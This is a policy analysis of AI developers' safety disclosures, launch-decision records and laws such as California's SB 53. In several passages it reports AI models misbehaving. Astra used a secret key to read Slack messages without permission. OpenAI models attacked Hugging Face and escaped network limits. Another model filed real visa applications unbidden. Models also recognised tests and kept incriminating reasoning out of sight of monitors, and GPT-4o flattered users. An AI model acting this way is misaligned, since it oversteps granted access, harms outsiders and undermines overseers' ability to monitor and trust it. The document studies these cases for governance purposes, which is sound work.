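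The clearest disagreement in the card is over whether Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more likely to act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI concludes that it is. Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it found are not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often noticed that it was being tested and Apollo had so little time. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and gives the alignment results as its reason for confidence in releasing the model anyway. If those results are weak evidence, OpenAI has less reason for that confidence.

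OpenAI also has evidence from a test closer to ordinary use than an invented scenario. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step of 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where it found signs that either model suspected a test. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and it found elsewhere that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour by Astra.

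By the end of September, OpenAI had listed six changes to the card, each with a date. On 9 September it added a warning that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart it thought might confuse readers, and later corrected some health scores after finding a mistake in how it had set up the tests. Other developers should publish dated lists of changes too. They should also keep earlier versions available so that readers can compare corrected scores with the originals.

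Apollo's caveat is especially valuable because OpenAI could have kept it out. Contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing results from an unreleased version of a model.

### Whether detailed results would help attackers

Companies object that detailed test results could teach people how to misuse a model. This is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the prompts that got past a model's refusals, which an attacker could reuse, or the points where novices got stuck in a biology trial, which would show other novices what to ask about. The objection doesn't apply to the version tested or the number of trials, which are no use to an attacker.

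Bowen and colleagues accept the concern and propose that companies tell the public, at minimum, whether the model crossed a threshold the company had set in advance. Government testers would get the detailed methods and results. The Seoul commitments similarly give the company's home government the information that is too sensitive to publish.

Disclosing only whether a model stayed under a threshold leaves out how close it came. If the limit is 80%, a model that scored 79% and one that scored 30% both pass, but the public would have good reason to want more testing of the first. Publishing the score would not reveal dangerous knowledge. It might show criminals which model is most worth attacking, but they can learn about as much by trying the released products. The concern is more serious for an unreleased model, because a high score could attract people who want to steal it.

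Summaries can also be too short to be useful. Meta's public account of its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, was one sentence, in which Meta said it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues could not tell from this whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off, which Meta could have stated in a few words without helping anyone build a weapon.

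Developers can often describe a failure safely too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission. Customers can learn from this description what to guard against, and it gives an attacker almost no useful information. Biology results are harder to disclose safely, because even naming the laboratory step a model helped with may be dangerous. A government testing body should see those results in full, and could then publish a short statement on whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion.

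## Disclosing how a launch decision was made

A safety review ends in a finding, for example that a model is below the High threshold or that its safeguards will stop most attacks. Executives then make the launch decision, and they also have to consider customers, rivals, costs and perhaps an announced date. They may release a model with restrictions after a bad finding, or hold back one that passed. System cards mostly report findings, so a reader may not learn who approved the launch, what advice they had, or whether the date affected the decision.

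### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

The three companies' 2025 policies divide the roles as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who test the model, with internal and sometimes outside reviewers | Staff who write the safety case |
| Decides | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council |
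| Can overrule | Board of directors | Nobody named, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision before release | Nobody named |

Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies. In the versions discussed here, only OpenAI said who could reverse a launch decision. Anthropic's two decision-makers had to send their decision, with the evidence and any feedback, to the board and the Trust before going ahead. That gave the directors a chance to object, and a board can replace a chief executive, but the policy gave neither body an explicit veto. Google named three councils that might approve its response when a model reached a threshold but didn't specify which one would, so an outsider could not know in advance which council's decision to ask about.

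OpenAI describes its arrangements in more detail. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The 2025 framework does not name the members, but Sandhini Agarwal was leading the group at the time, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By August 2026 Axios listed her among the company's recent departures. The board's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent of management. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it.

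OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and to give employees who ask a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major deployments, it promises to publish its reasoning and any other decisive context, subject to redaction. A fixed launch date could be decisive context, so outsiders can cite this promise when they ask about one. An explanation matters most when leadership rejects the group's advice, but OpenAI does not specifically promise to record leadership's reasons in that case.

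### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter them, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and urge impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

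OpenAI first explained this in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". On 2 May the company published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good report on a computer outage. OpenAI explained that it had begun to reward the model in training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. This and several other changes had each looked useful, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

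Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, though, said the model felt slightly off, and they were mostly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery during this hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It went ahead because the trial users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

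This is a good disclosure because OpenAI separates what the testers found from what the company decided, and explains the decision so that outsiders can criticize the reasoning. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would probably pass such a trial, so the result was a poor reason to overrule the testers.

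OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether there was a target date. It also did not say how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out fine. If testers had doubts about half of all updates, executives could hardly have stopped every one, so overruling them this time looks much less careless than it would if they had raised such doubts only twice in a year.

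OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the numbers look good, and to explain the known limitations of each update. Anyone can check the second promise by reading the release notes, but the first is harder to check because a blocked update normally leaves no public record.

The Preparedness Framework covers an update only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not already address, so the Safety Advisory Group would probably never have considered this one. A rule that required decision records only for models near a threshold would not have covered it either. Writing a few lines about each update would be a small burden for a developer whose product has this many users.

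### The emails about monitoring

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that, months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

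In the rest of the article, published by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees said that colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and that executives had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety and took every security report seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising concerns and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

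As reported, Pusateri neither disputed the emails nor explained the executives' answer. The Times had seen the messages, but it paraphrased them and did not name the executives who replied. It also did not say which tests the employees meant, so readers cannot tell whether monitoring those tests better would have prevented the July attack. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article disclosed. The emails are still unusually direct evidence of launch pressure. Vaughan's study of Challenger suggested that outsiders would rarely find a message in which somebody gave up safety to meet a date, and this exchange is close to one.

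The executives may have had a better reason than the one they reportedly gave, such as a belief that the test environment was secure enough without more monitoring. If they had been required to keep a decision record, they would have had to write that reason down beside the employees' concern. They might still have made the same decision, but after the models escaped, anyone reading the record could have seen that the belief was wrong and asked why the executives had held it.

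A record that covered only the launch would have missed this exchange. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its security chief, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. So the person who approves a launch may never hear about a concern that somebody else dismissed months earlier. Concerns can also stay open for years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported that some staff had questioned the company's security practices before ChatGPT came out in 2022. A launch record should therefore list any serious unresolved concern that staff raised during development.

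### Astra and the model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI made at least five major decisions to slow down, restrict or stop its models in August and September 2026, and gave some reason for each.

| Date | Decision | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slow the release of Astra | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Axios |
| 18 August | Announce a two-week pause in some training | Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety | Axios |
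| 3 September | Release Astra with restrictions | Astra was Critical but had stronger safeguards | OpenAI |
| After 20 September | Stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had got round the network restrictions | IT之家 |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers had raised security concerns | DT Next |

Astra's release was a compromise between launching and waiting. Selected customers got the model first, and OpenAI limited access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Outsiders learned more than usual about this launch decision from the system card and the earlier post on the Critical rating. They still do not know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, or whether anyone wanted to delay it to give Apollo more than three days with the model.

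OpenAI was generally clearer about why it stopped than about when it could resume. It said it would resume training after the September pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported, but outsiders cannot check a company's confidence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause as a sign that developers could give themselves enough time to meet reasonable standards. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. A developer could address this concern by publishing the test or repair that would end a pause when the pause begins.

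InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said its pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, but said that its decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Even when two companies both delay work, whether each did so for safety or for another reason affects what outsiders can infer about how it will behave next time.

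The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a launch, yet the public knows less about it than about the release of Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That fits OpenAI's explanation that it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but neither account shows how far the model fell short. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse than Astra, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the September incident. If OpenAI did raise its standard, Astra, which customers were already using, might have failed it too.

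A system card would normally help settle this, but developers write system cards for models they release. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists one for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the same series, published on 26 October. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning covers "major deployments", which excludes a model it decides not to deploy. Developers should write the same record when they cancel or postpone a launch. They could immediately publish which requirement the model failed and its score, and leave out how the model got past its limits.

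### A model decision record

The record below is for an invented model, Larch 4, which can browse the web and buy things for its user.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to all customers on 14 May, with purchasing switched off |
| Decided | 11 May, 16:30, by the chief executive |
| Advice | Safety review group, 10 May. Five members favoured release on the conditions below, and two wanted a two-week delay |
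| Deadline | In March the head of product chose 7 May, to match a customer conference. The chief executive moved it to 14 May because testing started late. Two more weeks would postpone about $6 million in sales |
| Version tested | The version saved on 28 April, with no training since |
| Evidence | Hacking: solved 31% of tasks with its refusals removed, against a threshold of 50%. Unauthorised actions: 4 in 3,000 trials, over 150 scenarios, of which 12 involved purchasing |
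| Not done | Five of the ten planned days of expert attacks on the safeguards |
| First objection, from the head of agent testing | All four unauthorised actions were purchases, and 12 scenarios are too few |
| Answer | Accepted. Purchasing stays off until the team has run 60 more scenarios and the group has reviewed the results |
| Second objection, from a misuse reviewer | Five days of attacks cannot show that the safeguards will hold. The chance that someone reliably bypasses them within a month is about 10% |
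| Answer | Rejected. The same safeguards withstood ten days of attacks on Larch 3, and staff can block an account within an hour. The chief executive puts the chance at 1%. The reviewer maintains the objection |
| Conditions | Expert attacks continue until 19 May. If anyone finds a reliable bypass, the head of security restricts access that day, without needing approval |
| Follow-up | On 14 June, compare both estimates with what happened |

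The first objection shows why a record should include more than the overall failure rate. Four failures in 3,000 trials is a rate of 0.13%. But if the testers ran every scenario equally often, only 240 trials involved purchasing, and the failure rate in those was 1.7%. The chief executive could accept this objection and still keep the launch date, because it concerned only one feature.

Each objector writes their own entry and can respond to the answer, so that the executive who rejected an objection doesn't also choose how to describe it. The deadline entry names the person who set the date and states the consequences of missing it, so readers can see how much pressure there was without guessing anyone's motives. The developer could publish most of the record on release day, leaving out the sales figure and any job titles that would identify a junior employee. An independent assessor could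 see the full record.

### An executive overrules a reviewer and is right

The chief executive rejected the second objection. Suppose that the remaining attacks on Larch 4 fail and a month passes without anyone bypassing the safeguards. That month would be almost no evidence that her estimate was better than the reviewer's, because it would be 99% likely if her estimate were correct and 90% likely if his were. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should then give hers a probability of about 52%.

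After twenty launches with the same disagreement and no bypass, that probability would rise to about 87%, assuming the launches are independent and one of the two estimates is right. The company would then have good reason to relax the reviewer's standard openly instead of overruling him each time. Neither the company nor anyone else could learn this without written estimates.

A run of successes can also lead people to underestimate risk, as happened at NASA before Challenger. The follow-up should therefore include near misses, such as a bypass that staff caught before anyone used it to do harm.

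Publishing the record could make executives too timid. A chief executive who knows that any rejected objection might appear in a newspaper may needlessly delay a useful model. Drug regulation suggests that this is not inevitable. The FDA published the objections to Janet Woodcock's approval of eteplirsen, and she became the agency's acting commissioner less than five years later. Whether she was right about the drug is still in dispute. A company can also protect its executives by publishing the records of launches that went well, because outsiders who see rejected objections only after disasters will come to think that rejecting one is always reckless.

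### Defensive records, lawyers and hindsight

Companies may argue that people will write such records mainly to protect themselves. Reviewers could object to everything so that nobody can blame them later, and executives could give noncommittal answers.

The US Federal Reserve offers some evidence on how officials react to disclosure. Its interest-rate committee taped its meetings, and most members thought staff erased the tapes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) also found that less experienced members conformed more, but that they prepared better too. It concluded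 that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the effect of greater conformity.

So the objection has some force even when publication is years away. But a decision record is less intrusive than a transcript because it contains only the final objections and answers, not the discussion. Staff can still raise a tentative worry or change their minds without having it recorded. Asking reviewers for a probability and a proposed remedy would also discourage them from objecting to everything, since the follow-up would show whose warnings tended to come true.

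Lawyers will want to read the record first, because anyone who sues the company will quote it. They may soften an engineer's objection until it means little. If they write the record as part of their legal advice, the company may claim that it is privileged and need not be shown to a court. Some legal checking is reasonable, but much of the Larch record is dates and numbers, which are hard to soften. The company can also lock the objectors' entries at the time of the decision and let lawyers add comments without changing the text.

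A stronger remedy would be to give companies' decision records legal protection. American law bars people who sue over an air crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, so that the board can investigate without deciding who pays. Similar protection would be harder to justify for a developer's records, because the board is independent of the airline, whereas the developer's records describe its own conduct. People the developer had injured could also lose their best evidence.

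Confidential disclosure is a better first step. An assessor could read the full record and publish an opinion on whether the public version is fair. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how an assessor and a developer might handle disputes. Apollo can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

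Hindsight is a problem for anyone who reads a record after an accident. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision more highly when they read that the patient had survived, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. People who read the Larch record after a serious bypass would probably judge the chief executive more harshly than if they had read it before.

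Readers are more likely to judge a launch decision by its outcome if the record is published late, because by then they know what happened. Publishing it immediately puts more pressure on the people who write it. A developer can reduce both problems by giving the full record to an assessor on the day of the decision and publishing the detailed objections six months or a year later. The assessor could then compare the two versions to confirm that nobody had changed the text in the meantime. Readers would still know the outcome, but they would also see the odds each person had given beforehand.

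### The same record for internal deployment

A developer's own staff may use a model for months before any customer does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that this period has its own dangers. The model may have fewer safeguards than the customer version and more access to the company's systems. Staff may also use it to build the next model. If it secretly pursued goals that its developers did not intend, it could influence its successors or the research meant to make them safe. The report concerns systems more advanced than those of early 2025, and much of it is speculative. But the Hugging Face attack has already shown that a model can harm outsiders without being available to customers.

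Competition may also lead developers to keep some models internal for longer. Stix and colleagues expect that a developer whose model speeds up AI research may prefer to keep it from rivals. Records that begin at public release would then miss the most capable models.

Developers have begun to accept that internal use needs review. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. It also requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use if the model is rated High in cybersecurity. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. OpenAI wants safety documents to be required during training. These would set out the case for going ahead, and a decision record would add who accepted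 that case and who did not.

Most of the Larch record would work unchanged for internal deployment, which may not involve a customer conference but can still have a deadline, for example when a research team needs the model to finish its successor. The record would also need to list who is watching the model, who can switch it off, and what it can access, such as the internet, staff messages or the company's code.

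Stix and colleagues propose something similar, a system card that the developer writes before internal use begins and shares with cleared staff and government agencies. They also want a dedicated board inside the company to oversee these decisions. Limited sharing makes sense while the model is unreleased. The public could read a shorter version when the developer releases the model, or after a fixed period if the model is never released.

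Internal deployment has no clear starting date. Researchers try out many saved versions of a model, and writing a record for each would waste their time. The developer could instead write a record when a model is first shared outside the team that trained it, or first gets access to the open internet or the company's own systems. After that, adding a dated line to the record would be enough each time staff gave the model a new kind of access.

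## What the law requires developers to publish

California requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report on each new model they release, but it does not require developers to keep a record like the one for Larch 4. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The European Union asks developers to disclose more, but mostly in confidence.

### Who has to comply in California

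California's requirements come from *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter law that lets companies fill in the requirements as they work out good practice. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied legislators. For example, an earlier draft included annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but the final law does not.

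SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the publishing duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must still publish some basic facts at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. Revenue is an odd measure of risk, since a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold much. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but the revenue threshold would also spare a company like this at the frontier.

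The policy and the risk assessments cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The flattering update to GPT-4o would almost certainly have fallen outside this definition.

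### The policy and the release report

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy. The policy must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer that seldom used outside testers could probably say so and still comply.

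The words "comply with" matter most because a developer that breaks its own policy now breaks the law, which also gives each developer a reason to promise less in its policy.

A large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes routine details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under its policy. A system card can serve as the report.

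This deadline would have mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card came weeks late. If the model used enough computing power to be covered by SB 53, calling the release "experimental" would not have exempted it. The law exempts sharing a model with outsiders when the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it, but a release to the general public would hardly count.

The law requires much less detail about how the developer tested the model. A developer could summarise its results without saying how many trials it ran, when it ran them, which version it tested or whether the safeguards were on. The developer also largely decides when an updated model is different enough to need a new report, since the law only requires it to explain in its policy how it makes that judgement.

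### Changes to the policy

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its policy at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not define a material modification, and it does not require a marked-up comparison, the name of the approver, or a list of the unreleased models that the change would affect.

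The 30-day deadline allows a developer to change its standards, launch a model, and explain the change afterward. Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, in the year before the law took effect. A developer that did the same today could wait until 22 days after the launch to publish the change.

### What the state receives in confidence

Large AI developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are one of two kinds of report to the office that the public cannot request.

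A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The standard report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the law does not define "discover". In a case like OpenAI's, where staff missed the meaning of the warning sign in late May, the company could argue that it had not yet discovered the incident.

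From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes the names. Readers should learn roughly how often serious incidents happen, but probably not which companies were responsible.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the law does not assign anyone to compare the redacted text with the original, so unless the state investigates, the developer in effect decides for itself whether its redactions are justified.

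The ban on false statements may be the most useful part of the law for people who question developers. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it is following its policy. The ban is not limited to the documents the law requires, so it appears to cover interviews, blog posts and letters to senators. Suppose a senator asks whether a developer finished every test its policy required before a launch. SB 53 does not require the developer to answer, but if it says yes knowing this is untrue, it risks a penalty. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

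Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every twelve minutes, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a long-running breach might cost more. A large developer would probably still worry more about having to hand over internal documents in the lawsuit than about the fine.

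### The schedule, the dissent and the reasons

SB 53 requires the policy to describe how the developer reviews its tests and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest SB 53 comes to the launch decision. The policy must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. Both requirements cover only the general process, so a developer could write that a committee reviews the results and the chief executive decides, without disclosing what either did about a particular model.

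The release report may reveal a little more, because it must summarise the other steps the developer took to fulfil its policy. If the policy requires a written recommendation from a committee before each launch, the developer would arguably have to report that the committee gave one. The public may therefore learn more about developers whose policies promise more, so it matters which document counts as the policy. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it has named a different framework as the one that applies under California law.

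If SB 53 applied to the developer of Larch 4, the company would have to publish the release date, the block on purchasing and a summary of the hacking result. It could leave out the customer conference, the two reviewers who wanted a delay, the five days of attacks that nobody carried out, and the estimate that someone had a 10% chance of bypassing the safeguards. If the chief executive had cancelled the launch, the company would not have had to publish a release report.

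Legislators had some reason not to require developers to publish reviewers' opinions, since such a duty is open to free-speech challenges and might make reviewers less frank. But neither concern applies to dates. Two more lines in the release report could state when testing began and ended and when the company chose the launch date.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, but it gives developers much less time to report incidents than SB 53 does. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and has far larger fines.

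| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | General-purpose models, with safety duties for those that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations |
| Public documents | Safety policy, changes with reasons, release report | Safety policy, release report | Summary of training data. Under the code, also summaries of the safety policy and model report where needed to deal with the risks |
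| Confidential documents | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours | Full safety policy, full model report, and incident reports, mostly within 2 to 15 days |
| Audit | None required | None required | No yearly audit, but the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
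| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first law in the United States to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The law requires the audits every year from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's launch records could notice a skipped test or an ignored objection that the company left out of its public report.

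The AI Act itself requires developers to publish very little about safety. The only document they must make public is a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this, and developers can either sign it or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

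Under the code, a developer sends a report on each model it puts on the market to the European AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission. The developer must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which they would no longer be. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The code does not plainly require the developer to disclose the launch deadline or objections from its own staff, and the public sees a summary of the report at most.

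California and the EU have made nearly opposite choices about who gets information on a launch. Californians can read a report on release day, but their government receives little more about the launch than they do. The European AI Office can learn why a company launched, though it has few staff to question the company's explanation. The EU can also fine a company up to 3% of its revenue for a poor answer. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

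### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. State officials said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nobody has reported losses close to $1 billion.

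The remaining category fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour are exempt, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption might not have applied. The state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely found a way out, and that their conduct made a catastrophe materially more likely. A bolder official might have argued both points, but the wording gave OpenAI a reasonable case for not reporting.

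SB 53 therefore requires a report on most accidents only after someone has been hurt, which is too late to serve as a warning. Aviation rules are stricter and require airlines to report certain serious failures even when everyone lands safely. SB 1047 would also have covered incidents in which nobody was hurt. It would have required a report within 72 hours if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way its user had not requested. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen SB 1047, and on incident reporting he seems to be right.

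OpenAI notified the European authorities, but reporting alone would not have been enough. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that European rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

### Proposals to change SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that it was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request at length. The quoted passages call for mandatory monitoring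 but don't clearly require developers to report what they find.

OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but miss other incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The model hadn't bypassed any security or taken any secrets, so OpenAI's definition would probably not apply. But a model acting on a live government website without permission is still worth reporting, because the next such incident may be more serious.

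Besides defending his earlier bill, Wiener urged AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside checks. He made the appeal on 4 September with the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws. The three said that the pact should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

Newsom's proposals go further than OpenAI's. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to consult experts on strengthening the law, including by widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover events like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The recommendations came out in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would cut the deadline for reporting a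 critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and have the state set baseline safety standards, license auditors and order emergency shutdowns. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

Auditors would have to give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would largely remove the weakness in SB 53's redaction rule, because regulators would see what the company had redacted. The recommendations, as CalMatters lists them, still would not require disclosure of a launch deadline or an overruled objection.

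None of this is binding until the legislature acts. It returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### California's new laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two California laws about who may audit AI companies. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

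Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the rules cover audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits. They may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement, and they must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. Newsom's September order brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

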